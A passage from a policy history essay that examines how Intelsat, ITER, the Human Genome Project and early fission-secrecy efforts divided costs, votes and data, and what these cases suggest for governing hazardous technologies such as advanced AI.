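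West Germany is the strongest evidence for the idea that CERN kept scientists in open work. The laboratory gave German physicists a respectable place to do advanced research with no military purpose, and West Germany did not build a bomb. But its allies were also restricting its rearmament in other ways, so CERN deserves only part of the credit, perhaps a small part. For American physicists, the motives that Krige describes are evidence against the idea.

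The break with Russia may produce better evidence on whether CERN keeps scientists out of weapons work. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, told Physics Today that young Russians shut out of CERN might turn to China and other Asian countries, or use their skills for the Russian military. About 100 doctoral students had to leave in 2024. If many of them end up in weapons institutes while similar students who found places in Europe do not, CERN's defenders will have a stronger case.

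## Dividing costs, votes and contracts: Intelsat and ITER

CERN publishes its results, so its members have few patents or profits to quarrel over. Communications satellites were commercially valuable from the start, and fusion power may become so. The members of Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, and of ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, therefore had to agree on who would get the contracts and inventions as well as who would pay. Many members of such projects expect a fair return (*juste retour*), meaning contracts in proportion to what they pay. Intelsat used fair return only to choose between equally good bids, while ITER's members divided the machine itself into national shares.

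### Why the United States shared a network it could have built alone

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but well ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States had the money and technology to build a global network alone. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build the network with other countries. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before there was any international agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they couldn't build one.

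The American government shared the network mainly for political reasons. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Along with the Moon landing, he accepted a proposal for a global satellite network. The network would carry American television to poor countries and help keep them out of the Soviet camp, but imposing it on them would have been bad propaganda.

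The government also wanted to preempt AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States and planned its own satellites. Most traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. It was working on satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations to track them. Officials preferred satellites that keep pace with the Earth's rotation, because simpler ground stations could use them.

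The United States also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it needed radio frequencies from an international body in which each country had one vote. Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for an AI project, so it has reason to stress the benefits of sharing. But the motives it describes are prestige, influence and dislike of a monopoly, and nobody was trying to make a hazardous technology safer.

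### Who could outvote whom

The United States and its partners signed interim terms in August 1964. These used weighted voting, in which members have votes in proportion to their use, investment or contribution instead of one vote each. Each member's quota set its votes and its share of the costs and satellites. The negotiators estimated quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of places such as Hawaii and Guam.

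The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States a quota of 61.0%. Forethought's figure of 60.1% looks like a mistake, since the quotas add up to 100% only with the treaty's figure. Later members would get their votes through proportional cuts to existing members' shares, up to a combined 17%. The American share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61.0%, or about 50.6%.

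| | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took their full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Other European members | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, which the United States had by itself. But on fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, the charges and the larger contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. In 1964 that meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 between them, so they could not pass anything without the United States.

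The United States, in turn, needed other members' votes to pass a proposal. It had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations to balance the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. Those three countries had only 8.5 votes, so the Americans still needed another 4 from Europe. Any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply them, as could Italy and Switzerland together.

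After sixty days, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, if these were necessary for the first global network. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. Britain had 8.4, so its support alone would have left the United States a tenth of a vote short. These numbers can hardly be a coincidence. Under these rules, Europe could delay the network for two months but not stop it, and the United States could not act without allies.

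Newcomers would have weakened Europe's position further. Once they had their full 17%, the United States could in principle have reached either margin with votes from outside Europe. However, small members had to form groups with at least 1.5% of the votes to get a seat on the governing committee. In practice, according to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because a government that knew it would lose in sixty days had a good reason to settle.

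### Contracts and inventions

Comsat managed the network and hired other companies to build it. The agreement required it to seek the best equipment at the best price. It was supposed to spread contracts among member countries in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. In 1964 this favoured American companies, which knew the most about satellites, but it meant Intelsat did not have to buy inferior parts to please a member.

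European governments got access to technology instead. Contractors normally had to disclose any inventions that arose from Intelsat's work, and companies in every member country could use them without paying royalties. The UK Foreign Office text limits this free use to equipment for Intelsat's own system and excludes rockets, though Forethought describes it as free access to all inventions. Rockets that can launch satellites can also carry warheads. Intelsat's members shared the technology that was easiest to share, as CERN's founders had when they did without a reactor.

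The agreement also limited what members could lose. They owned the satellites in proportion to their quotas and earned a return on their capital. No member had to pay its share of any cost of building the system above the estimated $200 million. A member could leave with three months' notice, though it still owed money for contracts already signed.

### The promise to renegotiate

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones, with a target date of January 1970. Both sides expected the permanent terms to be less favourable to the Americans. But the interim terms would stay in force until they were replaced, so the American government could have kept its majority by stalling.

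It did try to make the interim period last. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. The agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the network, and took management away from Comsat after a transition that ended in 1979.

This is the best evidence that Intelsat held under competitive pressure. The United States, its strongest member, had a reason to break its promise and an easy way to do so, but gave up control anyway. By then, however, it had less to lose. It had used its majority when it mattered most, to get the type of satellite it wanted, and the network had reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

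The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat. The Americans had kept the original negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they feared Soviet delay and partly because they expected most countries there to want equal votes. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, whose founding agreement invokes "respect for the sovereignty and independence of states", but it remained small. Forethought notes that most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the country had less use for an international network.

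Intelsat's own members became more serious competitors. For years they had no good alternative, because Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979 and a 1965 American directive banned launching rival communications satellites from American soil. The 1973 agreement still referred to a single global system but included a procedure for approving separate ones. European countries opened a regional network in the 1980s, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. Much of Intelsat's telephone traffic then moved to fibre-optic cables.

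Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required the same cuts in poor countries. After the Cold War ended, the United States also lost much of its interest in winning those countries over. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its members had kept to the arrangement for decades, but their support weakened once they could buy or build the same service elsewhere.

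### How fusion came out of secrecy

Governments kept early fusion research secret because of the hydrogen bomb and because a fusion machine might produce neutrons for making bomb material. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, came to Britain with Nikita Khrushchev and lectured at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He described Soviet fusion experiments in detail to scientists whose similar work was still secret. Two years later, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union showed one another their results and some of their machines at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

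This required no treaty or inspectorate. Kurchatov's lecture revealed no bomb design, and scientists in all three countries had already found many of the same ideas and run into the same difficulties, so secrecy protected very little. In 1946, by contrast, either side could have lost a military advantage by going first.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev could not agree on missile defence at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, but they called for the widest practicable international cooperation on fusion. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community began designing a joint reactor in 1988. Fusion was a convenient subject for a summit because it was peaceful, expensive, and so far from working that neither leader had to give up anything his military wanted.

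ITER's members found it easier to cooperate on designing a reactor than on paying for it. By 1998 the design was expected to cost about $10 billion to build, Congress had lost patience, and the United States withdrew. The remaining members designed a smaller reactor at roughly half the cost, and the United States rejoined in 2003. China and South Korea joined at about the same time, and India followed. France and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, but Japan gave way in 2005 in return for extra contracts and staff posts.

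The seven members, counting the European Union as one, signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. It made leaving much harder. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, and any that left later would still owe its share of the construction cost. Europe, as host, could not withdraw at all. Admitting a new member and several other important decisions require unanimity. On other decisions, if the members can't reach a consensus, they vote with weights that reflect their contributions.

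These rules address a weakness that the American withdrawal had exposed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bold Ambition* (2021) argues that large shared projects need steady commitments of money and political support, and urges Congress and federal agencies to find better ways of honouring them. But a treaty can't make a legislature approve the money on time, and a member that pays late can slow the project without leaving it.

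### Seven members building one machine

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Its designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. According to ITER (2026), Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each.

Members make most of these contributions in kind. Each member has an agency that orders its share of the parts, mostly from its own companies, and ships them to France, rather than sending cash for a central organisation to buy them. A finance minister can then point to jobs at home, and the companies learn how to make parts for a fusion reactor. Юрьева reports in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%* that Alexei Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, says work for ITER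 restored the country's superconductor industry.

Several members wanted the same skills, so the project split similar jobs between them. Six of the seven members made superconductor for the main ring of magnets. Europe made five of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors and South Korea made four, and workers in France have to weld them together. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe's last sector reached the site in October 2026.

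The seven national agencies and the central organisation form 28 pairs that may have to agree on how their parts fit together, which leaves more boundaries to manage than a single buyer with one main contractor would have had. If one part changes, another member may have to redo its own at its own expense, and the central organisation can't simply move the work to a better supplier. In 2022 the project disclosed that the edges of some chamber sectors were the wrong shape for welding and that some cooling pipes had cracked, faults that took years to repair.

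Fair return probably made ITER slower and more expensive, but it is hard to say by how much. Parts can be faulty even when one company makes them, and nobody had built a machine like this before. Physics World reports that the pandemic disrupted the supply chain and quality control, and that an independent review in 2014 found the project in "a malaise" and recommended overhauling its management. Nuclear Engineering International adds that ITER's leaders replaced the planned beryllium lining of the chamber with tungsten, which raised costs immediately but should avoid damage later.

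ITER originally planned to produce plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. The table compares the two most recent plans, using dates from ITER (2024), ITER's account of its press conference, and Physics World.

| Milestone | Plan of 2016 | Plan of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | Brief low-energy test in 2025 | Research from 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
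| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for fusion power | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year gap in the first row overstates the delay, because the new plan drops the early test and starts with a more complete machine. The later milestones slipped by three and four years from dates that were already late.

Cost estimates for ITER had reached about €15 billion by 2010. In 2024 Gizmodo, citing *Scientific American*, reported a figure of more than $22 billion, four times the initial estimates. The new plan required another €5 billion for the central organisation, which the members were still reviewing that summer. Any total is approximate because each member pays for its own parts at its own prices.

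The project has done better since then. In November 2025, ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of schedule and had spent less than planned, though only relative to the previous year's plan. By July 2026, workers had installed six of the nine chamber sections, the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

### Why Russia is still a member

Contributions in kind also make members hard to remove. CERN ended its agreements with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia was only an observer there. At ITER it is a full member and supplies parts of the machine. ITER (2026) lists Russia with the other six members at the June 2026 meeting of the governing council. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the dilemma this causes for the EU, which has sanctioned Russia but relies on Russian expertise and technology for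 the project.

Late in 2026 a Russian institute agreed to send specialists to France to commission electrical equipment it had made for ITER, with work due to continue until 2031. An official at the institute told RusCable that sanctions had made the negotiations long and difficult (*АО «НИИЭФА» заключило соглашение с международной организацией ИТЭР о начале работ*, 2026). Russia and the Europeans kept the partnership even though both had political reasons to end it.

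ITER has therefore held under severe political pressure. It has faced less of the pressure that matters in a dangerous race, because no member could gain much by cheating in secret. The agreement lets members use the project's inventions in publicly funded fusion research and doesn't stop them from building their own reactors.

### A race that the pool did not stop

Neither project stopped a dangerous race, because there was none in either technology. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in satellites for prestige and influence, and their arms race continued outside Intelsat. Fusion has some military risks, since neutrons from a reactor could in principle make plutonium. But an accident in a fusion reactor would not set off a runaway chain reaction, so a company that rushed to be first would endanger its workers and neighbours more than the rest of the world.

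ITER's members are now in an ordinary race for fusion. Russia is building its own tokamak and expects its engineers to use what they learn in France. World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026) reported that the French research minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy in November 2026, during a visit that included the ITER site. The European Commission's first fusion strategy followed. According to dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy*, it proposes two pilot facilities that would open in the early 2030s, perhaps before ITER starts its research.

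Private companies are trying to move faster still. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a smaller tokamak than ITER, with stronger magnets, and planned to run it years before 2034. It can choose suppliers without the agreement of seven governments, though it also has to keep investors interested. If such a company succeeds first, critics of ITER will blame fair return for its members losing the lead. Its defenders can answer that private designers built on decades of published tokamak research, much of it funded by the same governments, and that ITER now shares knowledge with private companies.

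## Publishing results so that no one can own them: the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project gave its results to everybody, including companies that hoped to profit from them, whereas ITER's members negotiated rights to its inventions among themselves. Open release was a larger sacrifice for the genome project than publication was for CERN, because universities and companies had been patenting human genes since 1982. The project's leaders chose it partly so that no one, including their own laboratories, could own the human genome.

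### Dividing up the genome

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. In 1990 the US government began a project to read all of them by 2005, for about $200 million a year. Laboratories in Britain, Japan, France, Germany and eventually China took part. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's rules on sharing data.

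Human geneticists were not used to sharing. Teams racing to find the genes behind cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease often kept data and materials from each other, even after publication. In the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, the institute's scientific director, David Haussler, recalls that successful researchers held on to their data for as long as they could.

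The project spent its first years making maps, which show the positions of known landmarks on each chromosome. In February 1996, when 99% of the genome was still unread, the Wellcome Trust brought about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda to plan the sequencing. To avoid wasting money by reading the same stretches, the laboratories agreed to announce in advance, on a shared website, which regions they would sequence.

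A second Bermuda meeting in 1997 limited these claims. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* lists the terms. A claim lasted at most a year and had to cover at least a million letters. A centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before, so one that had released 5 million letters could reserve about 15 million. This stopped centres from reserving far more than they could read. It also gave them a reason to publish, because sequence they kept to themselves did not increase the amount they could claim.

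The centres set a common standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters for most of the sequence. They also planned to check each other's work by exchanging raw data and reassembling it. Two centres would get the same data, in the hope that they would compete to find mistakes.

### The Bermuda Principles

The 1996 meeting is better known for its rules on publication, which were proposed by John Sulston of the Sanger Centre, near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis. The two had worked together on the genome of a nematode worm, and worm researchers had been sharing unfinished data for years. In the last session Sulston wrote a draft of the rules on a whiteboard.

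The Bermuda Principles covered all human sequence from large centres with public or charitable funding. Centres would release "assemblies", stretches of sequence pieced together from overlapping fragments, as soon as possible. Some would automatically release assemblies longer than 1,000 letters every day. Finished sequence would go to the public databases immediately. People often call this a 24-hour rule, although the 1996 text did not require every centre to publish daily. The principles still called for much faster release than the American policy of 1992, which had allowed six months.

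Daily release helped the centres coordinate, since each could see what the others had done and how good it was. It was also meant to be fair. A few large centres were receiving enormous sums to produce data that every biologist needed, and the rule kept them from exploiting the data before others could.

The other reason was patents. In 1991 the NIH applied to patent hundreds of gene fragments found by a team that included the biologist Craig Venter, although nobody knew what most of the genes did. The patent office rejected the applications and the NIH later gave up, but several companies were filing similar ones. Publication could block such patents, because nobody can patent a sequence as new once it is in a public database. Some drug companies liked this idea. Merck feared that scientists would need permission from many patent owners to work on a gene, so it paid Waterston's laboratory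 to put gene fragments into a public database within 48 hours.

Some scientists objected to the rule. Maynard Olson, who had pioneered the mapping of the yeast genome, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open access and had no wish to patent sequences, but he thought scientists needed more than 24 hours to check that their machines were working properly. Venter and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data. Sulston replied that daily release was only a preview, which other scientists could ignore until the checked version appeared.

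Olson also questioned whether the rule was a good way to block patents. The centres were sequencing the genome region by region, and most of the genome is not made up of genes. He said later that if the aim had been to keep genes out of private hands, the centres should have sequenced the genes first.

### How funders enforced the rule

The scientists in Bermuda approved the principles in a non-binding show of hands. The Wellcome Trust made daily data release a condition of its sequencing grants that year, and in April 1996 the NIH told its own grantees to release data as rapidly as possible. The NIH could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave universities the first right to patent inventions made with public money. The agency warned that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and said it would watch for attempts to patent it.

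Scientists also put pressure on each other. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this pressure "punishment by public humiliation". Everyone could compare what a centre had promised with what it had released, and Waterston remembers that unreleased data did not count as part of the project.

Foreign governments were harder to persuade because they had more to lose from the rule. In the United States, an inventor could still apply for a patent up to a year after publishing. Many other countries had no such grace period, so publishing a gene could rule out a patent on it there, even if someone later worked out what it did.

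The German research ministry had promised a group of eight companies early access to data from its genome programme. Researchers could keep their data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months to use it before the public could. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, and his counterpart at the Department of Energy wrote to warn the ministry that Germany would not be participating in the project if it kept this policy. André Rosenthal, a leading German sequencer, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy. It later said that it could not trace any patents to the period of early access.

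Japan received a similar letter in 1998, complaining that finished sequence could remain inaccessible for months. The Japanese government never formally adopted the principles, but it allowed the country's leading sequencer to follow them. The French national centre followed them for its own projects without a written policy. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accept daily release.

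The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) stated that all participants had adhered to daily release, but Maxson Jones and colleagues found that adherence was less consistent. In 1997, for example, some centres released data only every three months because of technical problems. Even so, the centres published far sooner than geneticists were used to, and Germany gave up a commercial advantage it had already promised its companies, which is good evidence that the arrangement held under pressure.

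The agreement held partly because anyone with an Internet connection could check for missing data. This monitoring required no laboratory inspections, so it exposed little that members were not publishing anyway. A centre could perhaps have studied its data secretly for a few weeks before releasing it, but the longer it waited, the further it would have fallen behind its announced targets. The funders could also threaten members with losing their place in the most prestigious project in biology.

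### Celera's challenge

In May 1998 the *New York Times* reported that Venter was forming a company to sequence the human genome within three years, for much less money than the public project. His partners included the head of Applied Biosystems, which made a fast new sequencing machine. The company, later named Celera, planned to release its sequence every three months, sell access to its database, and patent a limited number of important genes. Venter suggested that Collins and his colleagues sequence the mouse genome instead.

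Sequencing machines could read only short pieces of DNA, so both sides broke up several copies of the genome and reassembled the sequence from pieces that overlapped. The public centres first divided the genome into larger segments and mapped where each belonged, then broke up and reassembled one segment at a time. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to find the overlaps. This method, called whole-genome shotgun sequencing, avoided the slow work of mapping.

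Celera's method was riskier, though, because the genome contains many passages that are almost identical. A computer may join the wrong scraps or leave a gap, and such errors are easier to fix within a chapter than across the whole encyclopedia. Venter's team had sequenced a bacterium this way in 1995, but the human genome was vastly larger. The public project's method also suited a group of laboratories in different countries, since each could take a few chapters and finish them separately, while Celera's suited a single company that held all the scraps.

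Some people called for Congress to stop funding the public project. At a hearing in June 1998, Collins defended it by pointing to the Bermuda Principles. He argued that Celera's promise to release data was not binding and that the company's managers or shareholders might change their minds. The committee was persuaded that both efforts should continue. Waterston later doubted that the principles would have had so much influence if their supporters had not had Celera to contrast them with.

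The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the public project moved its deadline for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003. It also decided to produce a less complete draft by 2001. To speed up the work, its leaders concentrated sequencing in five centres, four in the United States and one in Britain. This left Germany and Japan with a smaller role, although they had only recently given up control over their data to remain equal partners. The centres bought the new machines from Applied Biosystems, so the company was supplying both sides.

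In 1998 Department of Energy officials considered working with Celera, but the idea collapsed when the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out. The public project and Celera discussed a merger in late 1999, but the talks had failed by March 2000. Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for several years. The public project could not grant these rights without giving up open release, and Celera would have had little to sell without them.

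On 14 March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, issued a joint statement supporting the rapid release of raw genome data. The White House press secretary and investors mistook it for a call to ban gene patents, and the main American index of biotechnology shares had what was then its second-largest daily loss.

That June, Clinton announced at the White House that both sides had completed a first survey of the genome. Collins and Venter stood beside him, and Blair joined by video link. Although the public project and Celera shared the credit, they did not share their data. In February 2001 they published separate papers, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Weitzman (2001) reported in *The Human Genome Consortium paper* that 20 groups had produced the public draft, which covered 94% of the genome. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome,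 while the public centres continued and declared their work complete in April 2003.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

For up to two years, Celera had 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at its data, and academics could use it in publications. But nobody could redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to turn it into a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although it was publicly known that all these genes would be free by 2003. Venter explained that the companies "didn't want to wait for it."

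This delay made it possible to measure how the restrictions affected later research. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) first compared Celera's genes with others that the public project sequenced in 2001.

| | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Average publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
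| Genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences probably exaggerate the effect of the restrictions. Some public laboratories had prioritized genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes may already have been less interesting. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers written about each gene between 1970 and 2000, the gap in later publications fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene.

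She then followed the same genes over time and found that scientists published more about a gene once it became public. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the other 635, which it released in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes would come out first. Through 2009, scientists knew less about the genes released in 2003, although the difference was statistically significant only in some years. The extra year of restriction seems to have set research back by about a year.

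Williams concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20 to 30%, but her separate estimates vary more widely. For publications, the shortfall is about 15% of the average when she compares Celera genes with other genes and adjusts for earlier papers, and about 45% when she compares each gene with itself over time.

The restrictions could discourage even people who were allowed to use the data. One academic told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. A company asking for a licence might have had to describe its idea to Celera, which could then have developed something similar itself.

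Some of the missing research may have gone into other genes, which would make the overall loss to science smaller. Williams also did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If Celera's arrival sped up the public project, scientists got most of the genome sooner, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from Celera's restrictions.

The study also does not show that every form of ownership holds back research, since Celera's restrictions rested on contracts rather than patents. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation. The two findings may differ partly because publishing a patent application reveals the sequence, whereas Celera controlled access to the data itself.

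### Drug companies that paid for open data

In April 1999, while Celera and the public project were competing, ten rival drug companies and the Wellcome Trust formed the SNP Consortium to pay for data that they would give away. An SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism) is a place where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, and a map of SNPs can help researchers find genes that affect disease. The consortium planned to find and map 300,000 of them, according to Human Genome News' *Major Drug Firms Create Public SNP Resource* (1999).

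A consortium memorandum published by the NIH (1999) shows that each company promised $3 million and the Wellcome Trust $14 million. The companies' share was cheap by the industry's standards, as Celera's larger customers later paid more than $3 million for a single year's access to its database.

Ten companies helped pay for the map, which is surprising because any company that refused to join would get it for free. The charity covered almost a third of the budget, and Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* reports that this money helped attract them. The companies also had reason to fear smaller companies' patents. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application*, free release was meant to prevent smaller companies from patenting the same material and restricting research.

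The companies gave up a chance to own the map so that none of them would have to pay someone else for it. They could still patent the drugs they hoped to develop with it, and they continued to compete over those products, which would earn them far more. The consortium is therefore good evidence that commercial rivals will pool research at an early stage, when each is more worried about paying an owner than about helping a competitor, but it provides little evidence about whether they would give away a finished drug.

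### What open release did to the race

Open release made exclusive ownership of the genome less valuable over several years. Once the public centres released a sequence, Celera could no longer sell exclusive access to it. By 2003 it had no exclusive genes left, and it turned to developing diagnostic tests and other products. In the meantime, it could still charge companies that did not want to wait for the public data. It could also seek patents on genes whose function it had discovered, as could the public project's scientists.

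The race still sped up. The public project brought its final deadline forward by two years, partly because its leaders opposed private ownership of the genome and wanted to publish it before a company could restrict it. Open release can remove the prize for winning a race and still leave both sides with a reason to finish first.

Publishing the data openly also helped Celera more than the public project. Celera used the public data, but the public project could not freely use Celera's. Celera therefore received all the benefits of the pool without having promised anything, and added its own private work. Had the prize been more valuable, members might have begun to wonder why they should keep supplying a rival.

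The race was not dangerous. The public project was in a hurry, so it first gave biologists a draft with gaps, which it filled within about two years. The Bermuda Principles, drafted in 1996 to coordinate laboratories and discourage patents, did both reasonably well. They didn't prevent a race with Celera, but that was not their purpose.

### When the result itself is dangerous

Ending exclusive ownership does nothing to prevent misuse. A company that loses its exclusive rights to a gene has less to sell, but a government or terrorist group can use a published method for making a pathogen whether or not anybody owns it.

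Publication can also bring in new competitors or help a rival catch up, as the published American account of the bomb project helped Soviet engineers. Either can make a race more dangerous, even if publication reduces the profit from winning.

If, as Williams's findings suggest, easier access to genes leads to more diagnostic tests, easier access to a hazardous technique will probably lead to more attempts to use it. A person planning an attack has little reason to respect a contract, so licence terms like Celera's would not be much protection, and the material itself would have to be hard to get.

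A 24-hour rule is especially unsuitable for hazardous work. Olson worried that a day was too short to check whether data were accurate, and it would be far too short to decide whether they were safe to publish. Scientists can correct errors the following week, but they cannot recall a dangerous sequence after strangers have copied it.

Genome researchers have moved away from complete openness. Cook-Deegan (2017) describes how daily, unrestricted data release has had to adapt to new constraints. In *Human Genome Project*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, notes that most data from genome studies now sit in large controlled databases. These protect participants' privacy, but a similar system could share hazardous results with approved researchers.

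Someone would then have to decide whom to approve and check what they did with the material. The Bermuda Principles had avoided that work by giving everyone access. Governments that distrusted each other would probably disagree about who should do this work, and a single approved user could still leak the results to everyone else.

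## Agreed pauses: from fission secrecy to Asilomar

In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share hazardous results only with each other. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction two years earlier, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one, and he feared that it would lead to bombs. British physicists disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the version he had in mind. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried again in 1939 and failed, then got much of what he wanted in 1940.

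### Why the physicists published in 1939

News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that this would happen, and he answered Leo Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

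The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to wait. At the end of the month their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a more careful plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

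Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. He believed in open science, and his group needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which as far as they knew only two refugees were promoting. They thought the secret was out because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the same discovery.

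The French doubted that others would comply, which fits the assurance game. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Even with such a letter, they would still have needed money.

In April the French group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart suspects that the paper had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. Only the groups in Paris and New York had been doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between them could have delayed the news, though probably not for long.

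### What changed in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans could still publish, and their government's uranium committee did almost nothing about it. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own long paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi helped to show that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he complied when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner of Princeton also withheld a paper. He had worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also split, but he did not realise that this was the easiest route to a bomb.

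In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's route, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then setting up a review committee under the National Academy of Sciences. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee cleared the harmless papers and circulated the others to a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, and without government involvement, he had stopped the publication of sensitive American work on fission.

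Breit's plan closely resembled the one Joliot-Curie had refused. The main difference was the war. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Breit also had the Academy behind him and worked through editors. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, so its editor could stop a paper even if its authors, like the two at Berkeley, did not realize it was dangerous.

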